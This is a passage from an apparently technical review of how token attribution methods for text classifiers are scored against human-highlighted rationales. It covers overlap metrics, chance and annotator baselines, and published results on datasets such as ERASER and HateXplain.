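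The average also includes many selections much larger than a human rationale. When 95% of tokens are selected, even random scores capture nearly all the highlighted words, so the methods can differ only slightly. Shapley values beat random scores by 0.064 on the averaged measure and by 0.114 when the selection is the same length as the human rationale. A range concentrated around the dataset's rationale density would be more informative, with a few larger values to show how quickly precision falls.

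Studies should also use the same rule to select tokens for every method. Mihaila selected a fixed number of tokens for the existing methods but used a cut-off of 0.5 for ExpNet, a small network trained on human highlights to turn attention weights into scores. If no token exceeded 0.5, the highest-scoring one counted as highlighted. ExpNet had the best F1 on all three datasets, but some gradient-based methods had slightly better AUROC on CoLA and HateXplain. AUROC measures how often human-highlighted tokens outrank the others and needs no cut-off. Mihaila attributes the difference to ExpNet's training objective, but its more flexible selection rule may also have helped its F1. Selecting the same number of tokens for ExpNet as for the other methods would show whether it did.

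Researchers should report the mean and spread of the number of tokens selected per text with the scores, for each attribution method and for the human highlights. They should also report how many texts had no tokens or all tokens selected by the rule. If they choose k or a cut-off to maximize overlap, they should do so on validation texts, because using the test set lets the test highlights influence which tokens are selected.

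## Measuring the overlap, and what chance and human agreement would give

SHAP's top three words in the example review are "wonderful", "but" and "acting", and the majority mask contains "acting" and "wonderful", so the token F1 is 0.80. To judge whether that is high, readers need to know what a random selection would score and how well the annotators agree with one another. They also need to know how a paper defines its measure, because papers use "IOU-F1" for several different quantities.

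### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

Let $S$ be the set of tokens that the attribution method selects and $H$ the set that people highlighted. Precision $P$ is the share of selected tokens that people highlighted, and recall $R$ is the share of highlighted tokens that the method selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$P = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|S \cap H|}{|S| + |H|}$$

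For the top three words, precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 4/5. Intersection over union divides the shared tokens by all the tokens in either set, which gives 2/3 here:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|S \cup H|}$$

F1 and IoU contain the same information about a single text. The sum $|S| + |H|$ counts the shared tokens twice, so it equals $|S \cup H| + |S \cap H|$. Substituting this into the formula for F1 and dividing through by the union gives

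$$F1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank explanations of the same text in the same order.

Average IoU and average F1 over several texts can still rank two methods differently, because F1 gives more credit for partial matches. A method that matches the highlights perfectly on one text and misses them completely on another averages 0.50 on both measures. A method with an IoU of 0.45 on both texts has a lower average IoU but a higher average F1, 0.62.

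If the average IoU is $\bar J$, the average F1 over the same texts and selections must lie between $\bar J$ and $2\bar J/(1+\bar J)$. Readers can use these bounds to check what a published score measures.

### Four quantities called IOU-F1

Suppose the reference is annotator B's highlight, "acting is wonderful", and the selection is still "but", "acting" and "wonderful". The two sets share two tokens and together contain four. Depending on the definition, IOU-F1 can then take any of four values:

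| Definition of IOU-F1 | Score |
|---|---|
| F1 over spans, where a match needs an IoU above 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain IoU of the two sets | 0.50 |
| 2 IoU / (1 + IoU) | 0.67 |
| Share of texts with an IoU of at least 0.5 | 1 |

The original version of the metric compares spans. DeYoung and colleagues borrowed IoU from computer vision because they thought exact matching would be too harsh, since one extra token breaks an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They count a predicted span as a match if its IoU with any human span is above 0.5, and then compute F1 from the matches. In the example, the selection is three separate one-word spans. "Acting" and "wonderful" each have an IoU of 1/3 with B's three-word span, so nothing matches.

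IOU-F1 penalises scattered selections heavily. On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested the generator and encoder model of Lei and colleagues with and without human rationales in training. Training without rationales gave a slightly higher token F1 (0.322 against 0.285), but an IOU-F1 about a tenth as high (0.012 against 0.124), probably because the model found many of the right words without joining them into phrases. The two metrics give similar scores when the spans are whole sentences, as on FEVER, where one model scored 0.835 for IOU-F1 and 0.812 for token F1.

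The EvalxNLP documentation describes a metric that compares the whole selection with the whole mask and reports the share of texts with an IoU of at least 0.5. Despite its name, this metric does not calculate an F1 score. *X-MuTeST* also describes a comparison of whole rationales but requires an overlap above 0.5, so the 1 in the table would become a 0.

Applying an IoU threshold to the whole mask can also count a good ranking as a failure when the number of selected tokens is fixed. If the method always selects five tokens and people highlighted two, IoU cannot exceed 2/5, so the text fails a threshold of 0.5 even if both highlighted tokens were ranked at the top. The text also fails if people highlighted more than ten tokens, even if all five selected tokens are among them.

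Talukdar and colleagues use the name IOU-F1 for plain IoU. The ferret code computes the same quantity under the clearer name token IoU.

*Disagreeing Rationales* describes IoU-F1 as using a 50% threshold in its main text, but the formula in its appendix is 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), which equals token F1. Its results fit neither description well. If the formula were right, the IoU-F1 and token F1 columns would be identical, yet one model has 0.539 in one and 0.651 in the other. Across the configurations tested on HateXplain, the correlation between the two columns is 0.78.

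*HateXplain* uses the matched-span definition and reports an IoU-F1 of 0.130 and a token F1 of 0.497 for BERT's attention weights. If 0.130 were an average IoU, the limits on averages would keep the average F1 at or below 0.23, well under 0.497. The results table in *Disagreeing Rationales* lists similar scores for masked rationale prediction, 0.141 and 0.504, but gives 0.495 and 0.534 for a variant trained on union masks. The variant's scores could be an average IoU and an average F1. IoU-F1 more than triples between the two rows while token F1 barely changes, so the IoU-F1 column probably mixes two different calculations.

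The same doubt affects a main result in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. The paper reports an IoU F1 of 0.539 for its own model, 2.4 times the best baseline, but it takes the baseline scores from the HateXplain paper. On token F1, the model's lead over the best baseline is 29%. The larger gain on IoU F1 could come from the model selecting more coherent phrases or from a difference in scoring code. Rescoring the baselines and the new model with the same program would show whether the gain is real.

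### Scoring the whole ranking

A precision-recall curve avoids the need to choose how many tokens to select. It starts with only the highest-scoring token, adds the others in order, and plots precision against recall at each step. AUPRC is the area under this curve. Average precision estimates the area by adding up the precision at each step, weighted by how much recall rose:

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

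For the example review and the majority mask, the calculation is:

| Rank | Word | Highlighted | Precision | Recall | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wonderful | yes | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | but | no | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | acting | yes | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Average precision is therefore 0.83. The remaining six words add nothing, because recall is already complete.

Ferret's code instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, which gives 0.79 for the example. The difference becomes serious when many tokens have the same score. If an explanation gives every token a score of zero, average precision is 2/9, or 0.22, the share of highlighted tokens. The straight-line method draws a line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.22 at full recall, and the area under it is 0.61.

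Ties can make a worse explanation score higher on the straight-line area. If SHAP had given a positive value to "wonderful" and zero to everything else, average precision would fall from 0.83 to 0.61, but the straight-line area would rise from 0.79 to 0.81. Such ties are common, because ferret has an option to set negative scores to zero and some SHAP settings score only a few tokens. Average precision is the safer choice, and a study should state which measure it used.

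AUPRC measures how well the scores rank human-highlighted tokens above the rest, but not whether they provide a sensible cutoff for selecting tokens, so it does not replace the set measures. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, the correlation between AUPRC and token F1 across configurations was 0.50 on HateXplain and 0.65 on HateBRXplain.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between annotators for chance, can also compare a method's selection with a mask. The top three words and the majority mask agree on eight of the nine tokens, all except "but", so the observed agreement is $p_o = 8/9 = 0.89$. The method selects 3/9 of the tokens and people highlighted 2/9. Two independent selections of these sizes would agree on a token with probability

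$$p_e = \tfrac{3}{9}\cdot\tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{6}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{9} = 0.59$$

and kappa is $(0.89 - 0.59)/(1 - 0.59) = 0.73$.

Brandl and Eberle preferred kappa to F1 because F1 does not correct for chance and depends on how many tokens are selected. When they asked language models to pick out the important words in film reviews, the models at first returned 80% of the tokens, while people had highlighted about 30%. Selecting 80% of the tokens at random would give an F1 of about 0.44, compared with 0.30 for selecting 30% at random, but kappa would be about zero in both cases.

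Kappa differs from F1 mainly in short texts. If the example review had 100 more words that nobody highlighted and the method did not select, F1 would stay at 0.80 and kappa would rise from 0.73 to nearly 0.80. In a long film review with sparse highlights, the two are almost the same. Pooling texts can raise kappa in a similar way. *X-MuTeST* marks every token of a non-hateful post as 0 by rule, so including these posts in one overall kappa between annotators adds agreement that required no judgement.

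### Comparing scores with soft masks

A comparison with a soft mask can use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists of numbers follow a straight line. Cosine similarity divides the sum of their products by the product of their lengths as vectors:

$$\cos(a, r) = \frac{\sum_i a_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

Another approach is to divide each list by its sum, which turns it into a probability distribution over the tokens, and to measure the distance between the distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i/q_i)$, becomes infinite if $q$ is zero for a token where $p$ is not. In the example, this happens at the first "is", which has a small SHAP value but which nobody highlighted. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids the problem by comparing both distributions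 with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, m)$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. *Disagreeing Rationales* uses it to compare label distributions, but the formula works equally well for tokens.

The table compares the example's soft mask with SHAP values, after setting negatives to zero, and with an explanation that gives every token the same score.

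| Measure | SHAP | Same score for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.87 | undefined |
| Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.38 |

An explanation that contains no information can still have a cosine of 0.60, because neither list has negative numbers and so the vectors can never point in opposite directions. For a mask of zeros and ones with density $d$, the cosine of a uniform explanation is $\sqrt{d}$, or 0.59 at SST's density. Correlation doesn't have this inflated baseline because it subtracts the average from each list.

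Measures that use the size of the scores also depend on how researchers built the soft mask. *HateXplain* passes the annotators' average $r_i$ for each token through a softmax, which makes the weight of token $i$ proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. In the example, a temperature of 1 gives "wonderful" only 22% of the weight and leaves 40% on the five words that nobody marked. At a temperature of 0.2, "wonderful" has 77%. *HateXplain* used these weights as training targets and tuned the temperature on validation data. For evaluation, dividing each $r_i$ by the sum of all the $r_i$ is better because it leaves unmarked words at zero.

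AUPRC needs a binary reference, so researchers must either threshold a soft mask first or redefine precision and recall to allow fractions. *Disagreeing Rationales* says that AUPRC against soft rationales treats them as "a continuous relevance signal", but this description does not specify how the fractions enter the calculation.

### Averaging over texts

Researchers can compute F1 for each text and average the results (the macro average), or pool the tokens of all texts and compute F1 once (the micro average). ferret offers both and uses the macro average by default.

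Macro- and micro-averaged F1 can differ greatly when texts vary in length. Suppose a method selects exactly the five highlighted tokens in a short post, for an F1 of 1. In a long review with 58 highlighted tokens, it selects 58 tokens and gets 10 right, for an F1 of 0.17. The macro average is 0.59, but the micro average is only 0.24 because the review contributes more than ten times as many highlighted tokens as the post.

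The macro average suits most studies of explanations, since a user reads one explanation at a time. It is noisier when people highlighted only one or two tokens, because a single error can then halve a text's score. For long documents, the micro average may better measure how many highlighted tokens the method finds overall.

Readers can sometimes tell from published figures how a paper averaged its F1 scores. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports a token precision of 0.937, a recall of 0.579 and an F1 of 0.651. A micro-averaged F1 would equal the harmonic mean of that precision and recall, which is 0.716, so the reported F1 is probably an average of the F1 scores of individual posts.

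Texts with an empty human mask need an explicit rule. If the method also selects nothing, ferret sets IoU to 0, although the two agree completely. Scoring such a text as 1 would be fairer, but in a dataset with many empty masks, a method could then get a high average by selecting almost nothing. Reporting the texts with empty masks separately avoids both problems.

### What chance would give

Suppose a method selects a share $q$ of the tokens at random from a text of $n$ tokens with rationale density $d$. It selects $qn$ tokens, people highlighted $dn$, and on average $dqn$ tokens are in both sets. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

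$$F1_{\text{chance}} = \frac{2dqn}{dn + qn} = \frac{2dq}{d+q}$$

If the selection is as long as the human rationale, then $q = d$ and chance F1 equals the density. Chance F1 rises as the random selection gets longer, and is highest when every word is selected. F1 is then $2d/(1+d)$, and IoU is $d$. At SST's density of 0.346, selecting every word gives an F1 of 0.51.

For a random ranking, average precision is close to the density in long texts but well above it in short ones. Suppose people highlighted $h$ of the $n$ tokens. If the token at rank $k$ is one of them, each of the $k-1$ tokens above it is also highlighted with probability $(h-1)/(n-1)$. Averaging the expected precision over all ranks gives

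$$AP_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\,\frac{h-1}{n-1}\right]$$

Two of the example review's nine tokens are highlighted, so its density is 0.22, but a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.40. The table applies these formulas to four datasets, treating every text as having the average length and density.

| Dataset | F1, human length | F1, half the tokens | F1, whole text | Average precision |
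|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| HateXplain | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| e-SNLI | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| SST | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The e-SNLI figure of 0.35 is close to the AUPRC of 0.357 that DeYoung and colleagues measured for random scores.

Scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. An F1 of 0.40 is twice what selecting the whole text would give on Movie Reviews, but less than it would give on SST. The score for selecting everything also depends on the mask. In the example, selecting all nine words gives an F1 of 0.36 against the majority mask and 0.62 against the union mask.

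A program can score well simply because people marked many of the words, as results from a related task show. Huang and Lane (2026) tested programs that mark unsupported words in texts written by language models in *SHAM-Bench*. One program, PsiloQA, had an F1 of 0.547 on summaries in which people had marked 47% of the words, but only 0.072 on answers in which they had marked 4%. Huang and Lane attribute the difference to the program marking too much. Marking every word would give an F1 of about 0.64 on the summaries and about 0.1 on the answers, so PsiloQA did no better than marking everything on either set.

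### What human agreement would give

The overlap between annotators shows how closely one informed person's highlights predict another's. In the example, F1 is 0.50 for A and B, 0.50 for A and C, and 0.67 for B and C, an average of 0.56. Comparing each annotator with the majority mask gives 0.67 for A and 0.80 each for B and C, an average of 0.76.

Each annotator's own vote inflates the second figure because it helps decide the mask they are scored against. The published agreement for Movie Reviews and e-SNLI is inflated in the same way. "Acting" is in the mask only because both B and C marked it. If we score B against the words that A and C both marked, the mask contains only "wonderful" and B's F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.50. Leaving out each annotator's own vote in this way brings the average back to 0.56.

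The size of this effect is easiest to see for annotators who highlight at random. Suppose three people each mark every token with probability $d$, independently of one another. The probability that a token enters the majority mask is $3d^2 - 2d^3$, and the probability that it does so and a given annotator marked it is $2d^2 - d^3$. The annotator's F1 against the majority is then approximately

$$\frac{2(2d^2 - d^3)}{d + 3d^2 - 2d^3} = \frac{2(2d - d^2)}{1 + 3d - 2d^2}$$

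At a density of 0.25, three annotators who highlight at random would each have an expected F1 of 0.54 against their majority vote, even though F1 between any two of them would be only 0.25. DeYoung and colleagues report a human F1 of 0.799 against the majority for e-SNLI, which has three annotators and about this density. That score is well above 0.54, so the annotators do agree, but the margin over chance is much smaller than a comparison with 0.25 would suggest.

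When a study reports only the average IoU between annotators, we can work out only a range for their average F1. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an IoU of 0.35 for HateXplain. If that is an average over pairs of annotators, their average F1 is between 0.35 and 0.52, so a method with an F1 of 0.45 on HateXplain could be above or below the human level.

An attribution method should be scored the same way as the annotators, against each person's highlights. In the example, SHAP's top three words have F1 scores of 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00 against A, B and C, and the average of 0.72 can be compared with the 0.56 between annotators. The same words score 0.80 against the majority, but comparing that with 0.56 would overstate SHAP's relative performance, since a majority mask is usually easier to match than one person's highlight.

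That is still higher than the 0.56 a typical annotator achieves, but it does not mean that SHAP explains the label better than a person. Annotators differ in their choices, so a selection that sticks to the words most of them mark can match each of them better than they match one another. The majority mask averages 0.76 against the three annotators, the highest average that any selection of words from this review can reach.

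Human agreement also depends on training. For *X-MuTeST*, extra guidance sessions raised agreement from 61–80% to pairwise kappas of 0.79 to 0.89. A method that matched human agreement before the sessions could fall well short of it afterwards, even if the method's scores stayed the same.

### Baselines and confidence intervals

A study that reports overlap should also report at least the score from selecting the same number of tokens at random, the score from selecting the whole text, and the agreement between pairs of annotators. For AUPRC, shuffling the method's scores within each text gives a suitable random baseline because it preserves ties.

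A baseline that uses information about language but not about the classifier is harder to beat. Brandl and Eberle found that adjectives, nouns and verbs were the most common parts of speech in human highlights. In the example, selecting the four content words "plot", "thin", "acting" and "wonderful" gives an F1 of 0.67 against the majority mask, the same as SHAP's top four. In hate speech, a short word list might do well. *HateXplain* reports that the three most common content words in the highlights for offensive posts occur in 47% of those posts. If an attribution method scores no better than such a list, its overlap with the human highlights is little evidence that it describes the classifier.

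Confidence intervals should reflect the fact that a test set is a sample of texts. A common way to compute them is the bootstrap:

1. Draw texts from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. Compute the average overlap score of the sample.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

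To compare two attribution methods, researchers should compute the difference between them on each sample, using the same texts for both. Some texts are hard for every method, and the difference removes much of that shared variation. If one text contributes several rows, as when a post targets more than one group, sampling should keep those rows together.

Talukdar and colleagues report bootstrap intervals for their comparison of demographic groups. Their main measure is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest average overlap, and sampling error would put this gap above zero even if a method worked equally well for every group. They point out that small groups add to this uncertainty.

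Other papers measure how much scores vary between training runs. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports a token F1 of 0.651, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over five random seeds. This shows that the result is stable when training is repeated, but not how much it would change with other posts. The HateXplain test set has roughly 1,140 hateful and offensive posts. If F1 had a standard deviation of 0.3 across posts, the 95% interval from sampling alone would be about ±0.017. With the same standard deviation, it would be about ±0.036 for the 263 sentences in one of the film review sets that Brandl and Eberle used, so ranking methods that differ by one or two points on a set of that size requires a paired test.

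## What the comparisons have found

In most studies, attribution scores match human highlights better than random scores do, but the margin is often small. The best method depends on the dataset, the classifier and the rule for selecting tokens.

### Two early comparisons

DeYoung and colleagues tested attention weights, plain gradients and LIME on the ERASER datasets. For most datasets, their classifier was BERT with an LSTM on top, an older kind of network that reads text in order. They scored each method's ranking by AUPRC. The table gives the AUPRC of each method and of random scores, followed by the comprehensiveness of attention and LIME.

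| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Attention, compr. | LIME, compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

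LIME beat random scores by 0.156 on e-SNLI but fell 0.050 below them on CoS-E. No method did much better than chance on CoS-E, where the classifier chose the right answer only 49% of the time. A classifier that is wrong so often may rely on words that have little to do with the question, and an accurate attribution would then match the human highlights poorly.

Attention matched the human highlights best on Movie Reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all five datasets, while LIME had the highest. On CoS-E, removing LIME's top words lowered the model's probability by 0.223 on average, compared with 0.072 for random words, even though LIME's words matched the highlights less well than random words did. This word-removal test suits LIME, which fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with words removed.

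Attention scores far above random on ERASER's two sets of long documents, but at least the result for clinical trial reports is probably an artefact. Its AUPRC is 0.506 on the trial reports, against 0.014 for random scores, and 0.525 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, against 0.074. If all the tokens in a text have the same score, the straight-line method of measuring the area gives $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the rationale density. This is 0.507 at the 1.38% density of the original trial report highlights. Removing the tokens with the most attention also changed the model's output no more than removing random tokens did, as one would expect if the weights were tied.

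Atanasova and colleagues added a sampling version of Shapley values and tested BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of words. They used e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and a set of sentiment-labelled tweets in which people had highlighted nearly half the tokens. The table gives the mean average precision of the Shapley values, averaged over five trained copies of each classifier. The percentages show where that score falls between the random score (0%) and a perfect score of 1 (100%).

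| Data | Random | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.297 | 0.511 (30%) | 0.471 (25%) | 0.396 (14%) |
| Movie Reviews | 0.079 | 0.168 (10%) | 0.119 (4%) | 0.086 (1%) |
| Tweets | 0.573 | 0.716 (33%) | 0.789 (51%) | 0.605 (7%) |

BERT's raw score is much higher on tweets than on e-SNLI, but on both datasets it covers about the same share of the distance from chance to a perfect score. On Movie Reviews, BERT's Shapley values score twice as high as random attributions but cover only a tenth of that distance. The random score on Movie Reviews is less than a third of the 0.259 reported in ERASER, probably because DeYoung and colleagues tested against exhaustive highlights and Atanasova and colleagues used the original ones.

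Agreement with the human highlights depends partly on how good the classifier is. The LSTM had an F1 of only 0.57 on Movie Reviews, and its Shapley values matched the highlights hardly better than those of an untrained LSTM, whose agreement score was 0.084. But on tweets, the CNN agreed with people better than BERT did, although it was a slightly worse classifier. Atanasova and colleagues' figures for tweets therefore contradict their statement that agreement was always lower for the simpler networks than for BERT.

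Shapley values had no consistent advantage over methods that need less computation. LIME scored higher than Shapley values in five of the nine combinations of data and classifier. Gradient times input, combined with the L2 norm, scored higher than Shapley values in seven.

Part of the gradients' agreement with human rationales does not come from what the classifier learned. On e-SNLI, plain gradients from an untrained LSTM scored 0.410, well above the 0.297 for random scores and slightly above the Shapley values of the trained LSTM. An untrained network has no information about which words support a label, so this agreement must have another source, perhaps the position of the highlighted words in the text. Training raised the score to 0.502, a gain of about 0.09. Comparing the trained LSTM's gradients with random scores would overstate this gain as 0.205.

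The two studies also differ on which methods are faithful. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME scored much higher than gradients on comprehensiveness (0.437 against 0.180), while Atanasova and colleagues found gradients more faithful than LIME for BERT. Among other differences in the tests, DeYoung's team explained the predicted class and measured the fall in its probability, whereas Atanasova's team explained the correct class and measured the fall in the classifier's F1.

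### Hate speech and gender stereotypes

Talukdar and colleagues compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients on HateXplain. They explained the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type) and a version of RoBERTa that they trained partly on the human highlights. They used the median cut-off for IoU.

| Classifier | Int. Gradients, AUPRC | SHAP, AUPRC | Int. Gradients, IoU | SHAP, IoU |
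|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa with highlights | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

A random ranking on HateXplain has an expected average precision of about 0.33. From that estimated baseline, SHAP on BERT gets 15% of the way to a perfect score, and Integrated Gradients gets 28%.

In this study, the attribution method matters about as much as the classifier. BERT explained with Integrated Gradients and the best RoBERTa explained with SHAP both have an AUPRC of 0.52, so a reader comparing those scores across papers would see no difference between the classifiers. For BERT with Integrated Gradients, AUPRC also varied with the subject of the post, from 0.47 for posts about refugees to 0.58 for posts about women. Small differences deserve caution because the study's tables give RoBERTa's accuracy variously as 0.69, 0.75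 and 0.84.

Qureshi and colleagues also used HateXplain, as well as BullySent's Hindi and English posts. The best method depended on the dataset. When they selected a fixed number of tokens, attention had a token F1 of 0.58 on HateXplain and LIME had 0.19. On BullySent, LIME had 0.45 and attention had 0.21. In the appendix, they describe attention as the best method on both datasets, which contradicts the BullySent scores.

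Most of the HateXplain scores are also unimpressive compared with a simple baseline. Selecting every word of an average post would give an F1 of about 0.38, and more here because the researchers used union masks. Only attention clearly beat this baseline. The two gradient methods, at 0.35 to 0.44, did about as well as the baseline, and LIME did much worse. LIME may have scored poorly because it was fitted to only 128 altered copies of each post, which is few for a post of 23 tokens.

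The reported IoU and F1 also cannot come from the same selections. Attention has an average IoU of 0.33 with a fixed number of tokens, so the average F1 for those selections can be at most 0.50, but the reported figure is 0.58. Several other pairs of figures are inconsistent in the same way. The researchers may have used different numbers of tokens for the two measures, so it is safer to compare methods within one column than to combine the columns.

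The pattern from ERASER reappears on HateXplain. Attention agreed best with the words people highlighted, but removing the words that Integrated Gradients selected lowered the model's confidence more (by 0.72, compared with 0.64 for attention).

In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) compared four attribution methods on a BERT classifier that detects gender stereotypes. Three crowd workers highlighted the words that suggested a stereotype in each text the classifier had correctly flagged. Their highlights gave two human references, one with the words that at least two workers marked and one with only the words that all three marked. The researchers dropped common function words and tuned each method's score cut-off against the human reference. They then repeated the comparison on posts from a white supremacist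 forum and on film reviews. The table gives the average IoU, measured against the words that at least two workers marked unless noted.

| Method | Stereotypes | Stereotypes, all three workers | Hate speech | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
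| LIME | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

SHAP was level with the best methods under the looser reference but came last under the stricter one. The words "woman", "men" and "man" make up 77% of the highlights in the stricter reference. LIME probably gained from the stricter reference because it selected fewer words per text than the other methods and picked out more explicitly gendered ones.

For stereotypes, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention selected almost the same words, with an overlap of 93% to 96% between each pair. Methods that work so differently would not normally agree so closely, so the tuned cut-offs were probably low enough to let through nearly every word that remained after the filtering. If so, an IoU of 0.36 to 0.38 is roughly what a program would get by selecting all the content words without looking at the classifier. Jeyaraj and Delany report neither this baseline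 nor a random one. Their best combination of methods joined the words from SHAP and attention with the LIME words that Integrated Gradients had not selected, but it raised agreement only to 0.382, compared with 0.379 for attention alone.

### Fluent replacements and larger units

The methods so far mostly hide words by masking or deleting them, and score each word separately. Two recent papers change one of these choices and report better agreement with people.

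*LIME-LLM* (2026) presents a version of LIME in which a language model fills the gap left by a hidden word, so that the classifier reads fluent text. When tested against human rationales for SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, it consistently had a higher AUROC (0.5 for random scores) than ordinary LIME and Partition SHAP, so fluent replacements seem to help. On SST-2 it scored 0.681, slightly above Integrated Gradients at 0.665, but it still ranked an unhighlighted token above a highlighted one nearly a third of the time. According to the paper, gradient methods tend to put their weight on single words such as "bad", which suits references with few highlighted words.

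Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single tokens with scores for pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Pair scores are useful when a task depends on comparing two parts of the input. In one of the paper's examples, a claim and the evidence for it both contain the name "Rodney". A score for the pair can show that the classifier used the match between the two occurrences, which a separate score for each cannot.

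Both kinds of pairs agreed better with human highlights than single tokens did, even when the researchers measured agreement token by token. Pairs of phrases also came closest to the connections people had marked between the two parts. For sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, some of this advantage may come from a rule requiring annotators to highlight words in both sentences of a contradiction. A method that always selects one item from each sentence follows that rule automatically, while a ranking of single tokens can place all its top words in one sentence.

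### Highlights that language models choose themselves

A language model can also name the words that support its answer, with no attribution method at all. Brandl and Eberle compared such self-explanations with human rationales and with layer-wise relevance propagation. They used four open models: Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, Mistral 7B and a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B. None had any extra training for the tasks. The comparison ran as follows:

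1. The model classified a text.
2. If the answer was correct, the researchers asked the model to return the words or passages that showed evidence for it.
3. They ran relevance propagation for the same answer and kept as many of the top tokens as people had highlighted.
4. They computed Cohen's kappa between the selections for each text and averaged the results.

The first dataset had 263 English sentences from film reviews, with about eight annotators per sentence. The second had 250 sentences in English, Danish and Italian, with two annotators per language. The third, RaFoLa, contains news articles with highlighted evidence of forced labour, and the researchers tested four of its indicators separately.

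| Texts | Models | Kappa, self-explanations and people |
|---|---|---|
| English film reviews | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| English film reviews | Mixtral | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| Danish and Italian film reviews | Llama 3.1 | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| Abuse of vulnerability | all four | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Abusive working and living conditions | all four | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Excessive overtime | all four | 0.15 to 0.37 |
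| Physical and sexual violence | all four | 0.24 to 0.44 |

Agreement between relevance propagation and human rationales, measured by kappa, was around zero in almost every case, though slightly higher for the two Llama models on one of the English datasets. The models' self-explanations agreed with the human rationales more than chance would predict, by a wide margin on film reviews and a much smaller one on some of the forced labour indicators. The two kinds of explanation also tended to select different words. On the first set of film reviews, the words that relevance propagation selected most often for Mistral included "movie" and "film", while Mistral's self-explanations most often included "bad" and "funny".

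Brandl and Eberle also compared these results with figures that *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* had reported for the same English sentences. Highlights from different demographic groups agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.5 to 0.6, and the self-explanations of every model except Mixtral agreed with people better than that. However, the reference was a majority mask, which is usually easier to match than the highlights of one person or a smaller group, so the higher scores do not show that the models choose evidence better than a person would.

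The length of the selections explains some of the differences between models. For film reviews, the request limited the models to the number of words that people had highlighted in each review. This made the selections comparable in length but gave the models information they would not have for a new text. Mistral still exceeded the limit about a third of the time. Mixtral selected only 14% of the tokens in the first set, where people had highlighted 29%, which partly explains its low score. Even if people had highlighted every word it chose, its kappa would have been only about 0.57.

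The forced labour prompts did not limit how much text the model could select. For abuse of vulnerability, Llama 3.1 selected 23% of the tokens, while people selected 5%. At those rates, kappa could not exceed about 0.30, even if the model had found every highlighted word. A rerun with a length limit would show how much of the drop in agreement from film reviews to news articles comes from the harder task.

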